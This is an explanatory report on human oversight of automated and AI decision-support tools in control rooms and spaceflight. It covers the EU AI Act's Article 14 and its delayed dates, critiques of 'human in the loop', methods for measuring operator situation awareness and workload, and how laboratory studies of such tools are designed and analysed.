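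The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it in a safe state. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

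Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop in the strict sense. A system that acts by default could comply if people can oversee and stop it effectively. The article requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but it has no equivalent rule for power grids. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that supply AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In a control room, the company that runs the plant decides much of that context, such as staffing and shift length.

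None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

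Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install an advisory tool in 2026 and never have to meet Article 14, provided it does not significantly change the design.

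Deciding which tools are high-risk is harder. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk when it serves as a safety component, which the amended law defines as something that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples for digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants are not a separate category. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but software that predicts outages and warns the control centre is not, because the Commission regards it as one precaution among several that only "enriches" the operator's options.

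That distinction may be hard to maintain in a working control room, since both tools detect anomalies and leave the decision to a person. The Commission reasons that a false warning creates no outage, but an operator who believes the warning may switch loads unnecessarily, and one who relies on the tool may overlook a problem it misses. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so companies cannot avoid the rules just by adding a person.

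Adaptive systems like CODA may also fall under a ban in force since February 2025. Legal 500 lists emotion recognition in the workplace among the prohibited practices, with limited exceptions. Anyone estimating controllers' stress from their brain activity during real shifts would need to establish whether that counts as emotion recognition and, if so, whether an exception applies.

### The humanwashing critique

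Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor for most AI systems. In *Humanwashing*, they compare "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it can make a system sound safe without revealing what the person does. They argue that the phrase confuses two kinds of loop. In an information loop, somebody keeps a person up to date, as when a colleague "keeps you in the loop". In a control loop, information comes from sensors and instructions go back to the machinery. They consider "on the loop" not much better, because readers learn from it that a person could intervene but not what that person can see or do.

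Wilson and colleagues also doubt that adding a person reliably improves decisions. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combinations did worse than this baseline where the AI was better than the people, and better than it where the AI was not. Wilson and colleagues conclude that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, but the comparison does not establish that. A team can do worse than an excellent AI alone and still do better than it did with a mediocre one, or than its human members did on their own.

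Wilson and colleagues accept that supervisory control, where a person monitors and directs a machine that senses and acts, involves a real loop. The best reply to their critique for operators starts from this concession. The critique mainly targets systems that sort information and produce a decision, with no return path to the sources of that information. A plant operator has a return path because, when the operator opens a valve, the tank level falls and the new reading appears on the screen. Grid operators and flight controllers work in similar loops, so "human in the loop" can describe an actual arrangement for them.

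The reply justifies the metaphor but is not evidence that anyone is safer. The operator with the ten-second veto also works in a physical control loop and still cannot judge the action. Article 14 sets a more demanding test because it lists abilities that an overseer must have. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to check for them. One direct check for a control-room tool would be to insert wrong recommendations into a simulated shift, then count how many the operators catch in time and how many correct recommendations they reject.

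## Situation awareness and how it is measured

Operators need situation awareness to catch a wrong recommendation, and developers often say that their decision support tools improve it. The most influential definition, which the American engineer Mica Endsley gave in 1988, has three levels. They are perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker call her 1995 account of these levels one of the most cited papers in ergonomics, but they note that the field still has no universally accepted definition of situation awareness.

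### Three levels of awareness

Suppose a spacecraft's cabin is slowly losing air. In this invented example, the pressure was 100 kilopascals ten minutes ago and is 98 now, and the crew must not let it drop below 90.

- At level 1, perception, the operator notices that the gauge reads 98 and that the reading has fallen.
- At level 2, comprehension, the operator concludes that the cabin has a leak. A second gauge agrees, so the first has probably not failed, and the temperature is steady, so the air has not simply cooled.
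- At level 3, projection, the operator works out that the pressure is falling by 0.2 kilopascals a minute and will reach 90 in 40 minutes if the rate holds.

Awareness can fail at any level. An alarm would help a busy operator who never looks at the gauge. A comparison of the two gauges would help one who sees the fall but blames a faulty sensor, and a countdown to the limit would help one who diagnoses the leak but assumes that the crew has hours to fix it.

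The levels do not have to occur in order. The psychologists Kip Smith and Peter Hancock described awareness as a cycle in which people's knowledge directs where they look, and what they find changes that knowledge. For example, an operator who expects a leak after a hard docking will check the pressure sooner than one who doesn't.

### Awareness, attention, workload and decisions

Attention is where operators direct their mental effort, and awareness is what they know as a result. An operator can stare at a gauge without noticing that the reading has changed, or know the pressure without looking at it because a colleague has just read it out.

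Workload is also distinct from situation awareness. One operator might calculate the 40 minutes mentally while talking to two spacewalkers, and another might read the figure off a screen. Both end up with the same information, but the first has to work much harder to get it.

Operators can also be fully aware and still choose badly. An operator may know that 40 minutes remain and that the crew needs 15 to seal off the leaking module, yet still spend 30 minutes searching for the hole. Conversely, a crew that seals the module by following a checklist may survive without understanding the leak. Stanton and colleagues quote earlier researchers who said that a pilot with good awareness may fly poorly, and that an automated flight can go well even when the pilot has very little awareness.

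Better awareness therefore does not guarantee fewer errors. In *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (2022), Bakdash and colleagues combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Awareness scores thus accounted for only about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. Bakdash and colleagues conclude that a tool that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. An earlier meta-analysis by Mica Endsley was more favourable, but critics object that it included only statistically significant positive results.

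Poor measurement could partly explain the weak correlation, because random error in a score lowers its correlation with anything else. How much it explains depends on how researchers measure awareness.

### Asking questions during a simulation

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley also developed, tests what operators know at a particular moment. Researchers first analyse the operator's goals and write a bank of questions covering all three levels. During a simulation, they stop the action without warning, blank the screens and ask some of the questions. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records and restart the task. In the cabin example, they might ask for the current pressure, whether the cabin is leaking, and whether the pressure will fall below 95 in the next ten minutes.

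SAGAT can expose gaps in awareness that operators do not know they have. But because the screens are blank, it also tests memory. An operator who has not memorised a pressure reading but could find it in a second will get the question wrong. The questions may also influence what operators watch for after the restart. Researchers cannot freeze a real power grid or spacewalk, so the method is limited to simulators.

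In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic control, the screens stay on and the operator keeps working. The researcher signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the researcher times the answer. A long delay before accepting suggests high workload. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator either knew the information or knew where to find it, and both count as situation awareness under SPAM.

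A SPAM question can create the awareness it is supposed to measure. An operator who has not thought about cabin pressure for 20 minutes can look at the gauge when asked and still answer correctly. The few seconds this takes should lower the score, but a clear display could make the delay hard to detect. Answering also adds a task, and operators may put it off when they are busiest, which is often when researchers most want to know what they have missed.

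*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) combines 14 systematic reviews, covering at least 477 studies, and identifies 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. SAGAT has the most evidence of validity, and the reviewers suggest it as current best practice despite its practical drawbacks. Researchers had used about two-thirds of the tools with healthcare workers and about a quarter with pilots, so much of this evidence comes from outside spaceflight and control rooms.

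### Asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators fill in after a task. In its ten-item version, three items cover demand, meaning how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four cover supply, the attention the operator had available. The remaining three cover understanding, including the quantity and quality of the information. Researchers add up each group and combine the sums:

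Awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The part in brackets is the attention the situation required minus the attention the operator had to give. The table shows an invented case in which an operator tries two displays during the cabin leak.

| Display | Understanding | Demand | Supply | SART total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12 | 15 | 18 | 12 − (15 − 18) = 15 |
| New | 18 | 21 | 18 | 18 − (21 − 18) = 15 |

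The new display helped the operator understand the leak but also made the situation seem more demanding, perhaps because it showed more. A researcher who reported only the total would conclude that the display made no difference. If the display had instead left understanding at 12 and cut demand to 9, the total would have risen to 21 even though the operator understood no more than before.

Demand and supply may not belong in a measure of awareness. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators. Their answers about demand and supply varied with their answers to NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, while their answers about understanding formed a separate group.

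A more basic problem with self-rating is that people can only judge what they know about. Suppose ten things have changed in the cabin. One operator notices six of them, can explain all six and gives a rating of 9 out of 10. Another notices nine but gives a 7 because one of them is hard to explain, even though this operator knows more than the first. People who have just completed a task well may also rate themselves too highly because they assume that they understood it. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies that compared SART with question-based measures found no significant correlation between them. SART takes little effort to administer and does not interrupt anyone, but it is better evidence of confidence than of knowledge.

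The study by Wang and colleagues shows how much this matters. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles converged on them. They did this with screens alone, with a vest that vibrated to indicate where each hazard was, and with both. In the vest-only condition the screens were off. Each person completed three trials in each of the six conditions and filled in SART after every trial. The average totals were:

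| Vehicle | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |

People rated their awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest is sufficient by itself for awareness of hazards. The component scores suggest that the ratings may have been higher largely because the situation seemed less complicated with nothing to look at. With the drone, the vest-only total was about 5.5 points higher than the screens-only total. Lower demand accounts for about 3.3 of those points and better understanding for about 2. Across both vehicles, the gain in understanding from the vest alone was not statistically significant.

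People understood significantly more with the screens and vest together than with the vest alone, but the total scores for these two interfaces did not differ significantly, much as in the invented example. Workload was similar with all three interfaces and higher for the drone than for the car.

After each trial, participants also reported the number, location and order of the hazards. Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate these answers were, which could have shown whether people who felt more aware actually knew more.

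### Estimating awareness automatically

Software that adapts to the operator would need to estimate awareness continuously, without asking the operator questions. Eye tracking is one candidate, but it shows only where the operator is looking. An operator can look at a gauge without taking in that the pressure is falling, and eye tracking misses anything the operator learns by ear. Heart rate and sweating are even less direct measures, because they also change with stress, effort and movement.

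Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tested how well these signals together predict situation awareness. (This Endsley is Tristan, not Mica.) They used six kinds of sensor to record 31 people's eye movements, electrical brain activity, blood oxygen in the brain, heartbeat, breathing and sweating during a 24-minute simulated flying task. The task included managing fuel tanks, radios and an unreliable autopilot.

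The simulation froze 12 times, as in SAGAT, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. A perception question might ask whether a pump was on, a comprehension question whether the fuel in a tank was rising, and a projection question whether the tank would pass its limit within 30 seconds. Participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six. Guessing alone would average three, so if they guessed whenever they were unsure, they knew fewer than four of the answers on average.

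Smith and colleagues then built statistical models to predict the scores from the signals. They measured success on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The basic models reached 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total. Predicting from each sensor separately and combining the results raised the result for comprehension to 0.29 and for the total to 0.41. A version that used only eye movements and the brain's electrical activity reached 0.48 for the total but did worse on comprehension.

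The signals seem to contain some information about the scores, because the models outperformed all 50 versions that Smith and colleagues trained on shuffled scores. But the tests favoured the models in two ways. Every participant contributed data to both training and testing, so the results do not show how well a model would work on someone new. Each score was also an average over three successive freezes, so a score used for training could share answers with a neighbouring score used for testing. Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are accurate enough for real-time use.

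Another approach starts from the conditions people work in. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2007 to 2021. Five experts rated each event on 11 factors, such as training, stress and the quality of procedures. Chen and colleagues used the ratings to build a Bayesian network that estimates the probability that an operator has adequate awareness and updates the estimate from sweating and pupil size.

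Chen and colleagues tested the method with 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, who spent about 25 minutes handling a simulated steam generator leak. The estimated probability of adequate awareness fell from 0.778 to 0.762 over the exercise. It stayed within about 2% of the participants' SAGAT scores, which they present as strong agreement.

However, the SAGAT scores barely changed either, falling from 0.791 to 0.778 across the four phases reported. A constant guess of 0.77 would have been slightly closer to the scores, on average, than the model's estimates were. A useful test would need operators whose awareness fell sharply, so that researchers could see whether the estimate fell too.

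Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict SART ratings from the 11 factors, with an average error of 13.8% for overall awareness, and suggest that it could replace the questionnaire. Because the network was trained on self-ratings, even a perfect version would give a high score to an operator who felt confident but had missed something. They also found no significant difference between the probability estimates and the SART scores, and treat this as proof that the two are equivalent. That conclusion does not follow, because a small sample can fail to reveal a real difference.

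### A cause or only a label?

Accident investigators often write that an operator "lost situation awareness". In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel attacked this way of explaining accidents. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to become too relaxed when automation works well, but the dispute soon included awareness, workload and trust. They made three charges against such concepts:

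- They replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into specific things that researchers can measure.
- Nobody can prove them wrong.
- People apply them to situations they were never meant to describe.

The cabin leak illustrates the first two objections. Suppose the crew does nothing and the pressure falls below 90. An investigator says the crew failed to act because it had lost awareness, and infers the lost awareness from the fact that an aware crew would have acted. This explanation only restates the failure, and no evidence could count against it. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to spend less time on inferred states of mind and more on what people do, such as when they last checked the pressure.

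Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports all three concepts. They argued that researchers can measure awareness through behaviour, physiology and self-ratings, and can distinguish it from performance. They also rejected the claim that the concepts are unfalsifiable. For example, a theory that awareness predicts performance fails if the two are unrelated.

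The reply works for experiments in which researchers measure awareness separately from the outcome. If they freeze the simulation before the crew has to act and ask about the pressure, a wrong answer is evidence of poor awareness whatever the crew does next. The reply works much less well for accident reports, because nobody questioned the operators at the time and the investigator already knows how events turned out.

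The correlation of 0.26 that Bakdash and colleagues found between situation awareness and performance supports both sides. If awareness were only another name for good performance, the correlation should be much higher, so the concept seems to describe something distinct. Researchers also tested the prediction that awareness matters a great deal for performance and found only a weak relationship, which would be impossible if the concept were untestable. But because awareness predicts performance so weakly, it is a poor explanation for any particular accident.

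Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later broadened their criticism to the whole field in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. They argue that the field treats people as unreliable parts of a machine and tries to make them less variable, even though systems depend on people adapting when designs fall short. They cite operating-theatre teams who had to reconfigure a new monitor before each procedure so they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

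SAGAT scores operators against questions that researchers wrote in advance, so an experienced operator who has found a better sign of a leak than the official gauge could get a low score for not knowing the gauge reading. Interviewing operators before writing the questions should reduce this risk, but it cannot cover signs they discover later.

### Awareness across a team and its tools

Dekker also objected on moral grounds that once researchers treat lost awareness as a cause, investigators and courts can blame an operator for losing it. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) accepts this objection to theories that locate awareness in one person's head, but replies that systems, rather than people, lose awareness.

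Distributed situation awareness is the view that awareness belongs to a whole group of people and the equipment they use. In Endsley's earlier account, team awareness depends on whether each member knows what their own job requires, and whether members whose jobs overlap have the same understanding of the overlapping part. Stanton and colleagues, who helped to develop the distributed view, argue that team members need compatible pictures of a situation rather than identical ones, and that they maintain these by exchanging information with each other and with their equipment.

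On a spacewalk, one astronaut may know that a bolt is stuck, the IV crew member may know how much spare time the schedule has, and the software holds the oxygen readings. No one needs all the details, but if the astronaut does not report the bolt, the IV crew member will keep relying on a timeline that is already wrong. Questioning each person separately might show good awareness of their own task and miss the failure to communicate.

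Stanton and colleagues use the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as an example. The aircraft's systems no longer had valid airspeed readings, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not know why it had disconnected or what control inputs were needed. An account that begins with the pilots' confusion leaves out the earlier failure to give them the information they needed.

The distributed view is useful for finding where information stopped flowing, but the original criticism still applies. An investigator can say after any accident that "the system lost awareness", which is as circular as saying that a pilot did. Calling a sensor "aware" also stretches the word, although the argument works equally well if the sensor only holds information. Stanton and colleagues say that studies have linked distributed awareness to task success, but several of the studies they cite are their own.

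They do not claim that one theory suits every problem, and they consider an individual measure appropriate for a pilot working through a checklist before take-off. For a spacewalk, researchers could still question the IV crew member during a freeze, but they would also need to question the people outside and trace which messages reached whom.

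## How laboratory studies of operators are run

Researchers test whether a tool helps operators by giving people the same kinds of problems with and without it and comparing their performance. These studies usually take place in simulators, because researchers can't plant faults in a working spacecraft or power grid. A careless set-up can create a difference in performance unrelated to the tool, or hide one that the tool causes.

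### One study from start to finish

Suppose a team has written software that advises astronauts on cabin leaks. The team first chooses a task it can score, in which the participant must find the leaking module and seal it before the pressure falls below 90 kilopascals. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020) recommends settling the questions and measures before the scenarios, and warns that preparation often takes months. The guide draws on Hallmark, a US military research programme that built software for space command and control and tested it with working space operators in week-long sessions on a simulated operations floor.

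The team then writes scenarios with planted faults. One might contain a real leak, another a broken gauge that falsely indicates a leak, and a third a real leak that the software blames on the wrong module. The third is needed to test whether people catch bad advice. Scripting the advice beforehand ensures that everyone faces the same errors. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) did this for decisions about landing a spacecraft. Participants believed they were working with intelligent software, but its answers were fixed.

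Planted events need reliable timing, and participants should not be able to guess them. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested pilots who supervise delivery drones for the company Wing. Staff manually triggered the simulated encounters with crewed aircraft, and one planned for two minutes into a task began after 27 seconds on average. The pilots also answered the same two yes-or-no questions about the near future in every task. The right answer was usually no, so a pilot could have scored well by always answering no.

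Once an ethics board has approved the plan, the team recruits participants and trains them, ideally until they meet a standard, such as correctly handling three practice leaks in a row. Many teams instead train participants for a fixed time. In *A Methodology to Assess the Human Factors Associated with Lunar Teleoperated Assembly Tasks*, Kumar, Mellinkoff and colleagues (2020) had people assemble radio antennas with a remote-controlled rover after practising for five minutes with the rover in sight and ten minutes from another room. Wang and colleagues, who tested the vibrating vest, let people practise until they felt confident, which doesn't show that they could pass a test. If participants are still learning the controls when measurement begins, their scores will partly reflect how fast they learn.

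The researchers first rehearse the study to find mistakes in the set-up. Each participant then works through the scenarios while the simulator records every action. In a debrief afterwards, the researchers ask participants what they thought was happening and why they followed or rejected the advice. The Hallmark researchers held a half-hour discussion with their operators every day and a longer one on the last morning. The operators spent much of this time complaining about basic functions such as sorting tables and searching, so Dominguez and colleagues advise fixing those before inviting experts.

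### Comparing people with themselves or with each other

In a within-person design, every participant works both with and without the tool. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in speed between people matter less. The drawback is that people improve with practice. If everyone used the leak software in the second session, and practice alone made people 30 seconds faster, useless software would appear to save 30 seconds.

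Counterbalancing varies the order of conditions across participants so that practice does not favour one condition. The scenarios need to vary too, because a participant who has already found a leak will recognise it the second time.

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A | Software, leak 1 | No software, leak 2 |
| B | Software, leak 2 | No software, leak 1 |
| C | No software, leak 1 | Software, leak 2 |
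| D | No software, leak 2 | Software, leak 1 |

Practice makes the software look 30 seconds better than it is in groups C and D and 30 seconds worse in A and B, so the average across equal groups is correct. Kumar and colleagues used a simpler version, in which odd-numbered participants started by operating the rover remotely and even-numbered ones started beside it.

Counterbalancing fails if people learn more from one order than from the other. Someone who uses the software first may learn from it to check the second gauge and keep doing so without it. That habit will improve their later performance without the software, so the study will underestimate the software's benefit.

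A between-group design avoids this by randomly assigning each person to only one condition. Sometimes it is the only sensible choice. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2025) tested whether rehearsing on a virtual copy of a rover prepares people to operate the real one. Participants could not unlearn the rehearsal, so the 24 people were split into two groups, only one of which rehearsed. The drawback of this design is that differences between people add noise to the comparison. With 12 people per group, chance could easily put most of the skilled participants in one group.

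### A fair baseline

What a study can show about a tool depends on what the tool is compared with. If participants find leaks faster with new software than with paper, the reason may be the software's advice or the screen, which puts all the readings in one place. Adding a third condition, with the same data on a screen but no advice, can separate the two effects. Suppose the average times are 300 seconds with paper, 240 with the plain screen and 230 with the advice. Participants are 70 seconds faster with the software than with paper, and the screen accounts for 60 of those seconds and the advice for 10.

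The comparison between Marvin and a paper-based workstation can show that the whole package is better than paper, which is useful to anyone who still uses paper, but not which part of the package helped. In the project's last phase, Hallmark's evaluators designed narrower tests that would show or hide the software's confidence in its alerts and keep everything else the same.

Unequal training can also bias a comparison. Experienced operators may have used the old display for ten years and the new one for half an hour, which favours the old display. Giving novices an hour of coaching on the new tool and five minutes on the old one favours the new tool.

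### Time and correct answers

The most direct measures are how long people take and whether they resolve the problem correctly. Researchers need both, since a participant who seals the wrong module in one minute has done worse than one who seals the right module in three. They also need to set rules for failures before they see any data. Kumar and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each antenna, then recorded a failure and moved on. They stopped the clock if the participant dropped a part. A time limit keeps sessions manageable, but it means researchers can't tell how much longer a struggling participant would have needed.

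Some tasks have no single right answer. Hallmark asked experienced space operators to judge whether participants' briefings covered the key events and whether their proposed responses were appropriate. Judges can disagree. They can also favour a tool they like, so it helps if they do not know which tool each participant used.

Performance and self-ratings can disagree. In the rover study, people took 27% longer on average when they worked remotely, but their ratings of awareness and mental load did not match this. Kumar and colleagues questioned whether the questionnaires were valid for the task. The extra time may instead have come from the slower handling of the rover rather than from confusion or strain.

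### Workload and the NASA-TLX

Workload depends on the operator's capacity as well as on the task, so handling the same leak can be a heavier load for a novice than for an expert. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes workload as the burden on the operator of meeting the mission's requirements. Researchers cannot measure this burden from performance alone, because two people may perform equally well even when one is close to exhaustion. Hart also notes that watching a screen on which little happens can produce high workload through boredom.

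The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings from 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The operator also sees all 15 possible pairs of the six aspects and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an aspect wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. An invented operator might produce these numbers after a leak:

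| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 960 |

The weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. The unweighted score, often called Raw TLX, is the plain average, 290 ÷ 6 = 48.3.

The performance scale runs from good on the left to poor on the right, so a low number means the operator felt successful. According to NASA's manual, this order has confused some people. If the operator in the example had marked 70 to mean "I did well", the weighted score would have risen from 64 to 69.3 and the unweighted score from 48.3 to 55, even though the workload was the same.

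According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), researchers now commonly skip the weights, which take time to collect and have no clear benefit. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two versions and concluded that "it seems you can take your pick", because some found the unweighted score more sensitive to changes in the task, some less and some the same. The two scores can still differ considerably. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) calculated both from the ratings of seven people and got averages of 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. A reader comparing a weighted score from one study with an unweighted score from another could mistake that gap for an effect of the tool.

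There is also no agreed score above which workload becomes dangerous. People rate a task partly by comparison with whatever they did just before, so a moderate leak may seem easy after a severe one. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) also question averaging the ratings. An average makes sense only if the step from 20 to 30 is the same size as the step from 70 to 80, which is not guaranteed for feelings of effort. The index is therefore safest for comparing conditions within one study, alongside the six separate ratings, which can show whether a tool reduced time pressure or only frustration.

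### Heartbeats and eye movements

Questionnaires interrupt people or rely on memory, so some researchers also record the body's responses. One such response is heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between successive heartbeats. To calculate a common measure of it, researchers take the difference between each interval and the next, square the differences, average them and take the square root. For example, intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds differ by 50, 60 and 50, which gives about 54 milliseconds. Intervals of 700, 705, 698 and 703 milliseconds give about 6. These examples use only four intervals, but real recordings last minutes.

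Heart rate variability tends to fall when people concentrate hard, but it also changes with fear, movement, breathing and speech. A drop during a leak could mean that the operator is thinking hard or merely talking to mission control. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes an experiment on monitoring drones in which the researchers kept the room's brightness constant and fixed the desk and chair in place, which few control rooms could do.

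Adams and colleagues combined signals from a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, armbands and microphones into a workload score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload. The pilots' scores generally stayed in the normal range. A computer model of the same work had predicted averages of 78 with a smaller fleet of drones and 92 with a larger one. The choice of method can therefore affect whether an operator counts as overloaded. Hallmark's evaluators tried wristbands and eye tracking, then dropped the eye tracking because it did little to help them find and fix problems quickly, which was their main aim.

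### What a small sample can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a within-person study of *n* people, the smallest average effect that meets this aim is roughly

2.8 ÷ √*n*

in standard deviations of the paired difference, meaning each person's score with the tool minus their score without it. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With 12 people the formula gives 0.81. A correction for estimating the spread from so few people raises this to about 0.9.

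With two separate groups, the formula becomes 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). Splitting 47 people into groups of 23 and 24 gives 0.82, or 0.84 after correction. The unit is now the standard deviation of individual scores within a group.

Testing 12 people twice, with and without the software, can be nearly as powerful as testing 47 people once. Suppose the times people take to find a leak have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and the correlation between a person's times with and without the software is 0.5. The differences between each person's two times then also have a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The study of 12 could reliably detect a saving of about 54 seconds, and the study of 47 could detect one of about 50 seconds. If the correlation were 0.8, the study of 12 could detect a saving of about 34 seconds.

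Both studies can easily miss smaller effects that matter. If the 12 people are 20 seconds faster on average with the software, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18 seconds slower to 58 seconds faster. The result is not significant, but it does not show that the software makes no difference. To show that any difference is too small to matter, the researchers would have to set a limit in advance, perhaps 10 seconds either way, and collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within it.

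In the drone study, six pilots supervised about 29 airborne drones on average in their first trial and 76 in their second, and their workload did not differ significantly. Adams and colleagues conclude that this result and others "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. They had calculated 89% power for a medium-sized effect, but that was for detecting differences between groups in how repeated measurements change. Comparing each pilot's two trials has 80% power only for effects of about 1.4 standard deviations of the paired difference or more. Every pilot also supervised the larger fleet second, so practice could have offset some of the extra load. The study is reasonable evidence that these six pilots coped, but not that fleet size makes no difference.

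Statistically significant results from small studies can also be misleading. In the leak study, 12 people would have to be at least 38 seconds faster on average with the software for the result to be significant. If the true saving is 20 seconds, any study of that size that finds a significant benefit will report at least 1.9 times the true saving. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of measures. With ten independent measures and no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so researchers should name their main measure in advance.

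### Who takes part, and how realistic the work is

Certified operators are scarce, so many studies use students. The drone-monitoring experiment had little alternative, because its system was experimental and had no expert operators. The 22 participants were all men with the same scientific diploma and good experience of video games. Recruiting similar people reduces random variation and so raises statistical power, but it makes the results harder to generalize to other people.

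Researchers cannot simply adjust students' results up or down to predict how operators would perform. Students have no old habits to unlearn and may gain more from software that explains readings they don't understand. Operators know more, so they may need the explanations less but catch more of the software's errors.

Realism matters most where it affects the operator's decision. A desktop simulator may be enough to test whether people can read a pressure trend, but it leaves out the colleagues, telephone calls and unrelated alarms that compete for attention in a full control room. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021) describes a study in which six people role-played a mission for three days using mock-up screens, which a researcher operated on request. Four of them worked on spaceflight projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the other two belonged to the research team.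 Having to ask for each screen made participants explain what information they needed and why. This was useful for design, but the method could not have measured realistic response times.

The study of Wing pilots was closer to real operations, since the pilots were certified for the work and used their company's own interface and flight simulator. But they had no contact with staff at the drones' bases, which is normally part of their job.

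Simulators also change what people expect. Urgent, unexplained faults are rare on the space station, but a laboratory session may contain several in an hour. Participants know something will go wrong and watch for it. They probably notice faults about as quickly as an operator could at best after months of uneventful shifts.

### Repeated use

Most laboratory studies last a day or less, but operators may use a tool for years. Over that time they may learn its weaknesses, come to trust it too much or start ignoring it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that assists decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

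Four effects are defined by comparing people at the same point in time who have different histories with the decision-support software. For example, after six months, operators who have never had the software might resolve 70% of faults correctly, those using it for the first time 78%, those who have had it throughout 73%, and those who had it until now but have just lost it 66%.

| Effect | Comparison | Change in percentage points |
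|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | Constant use against first use | 73 − 78 = −5 |
| Global | Constant use against never | 73 − 70 = +3 |
| Skilling | Use just withdrawn against never | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect. A one-session study mostly measures the immediate effect, so in this example it would show a gain of 8 points, although the long-term gain is 3. The skilling effect matters when the software breaks down, because operators then do worse than if they had never used the software.

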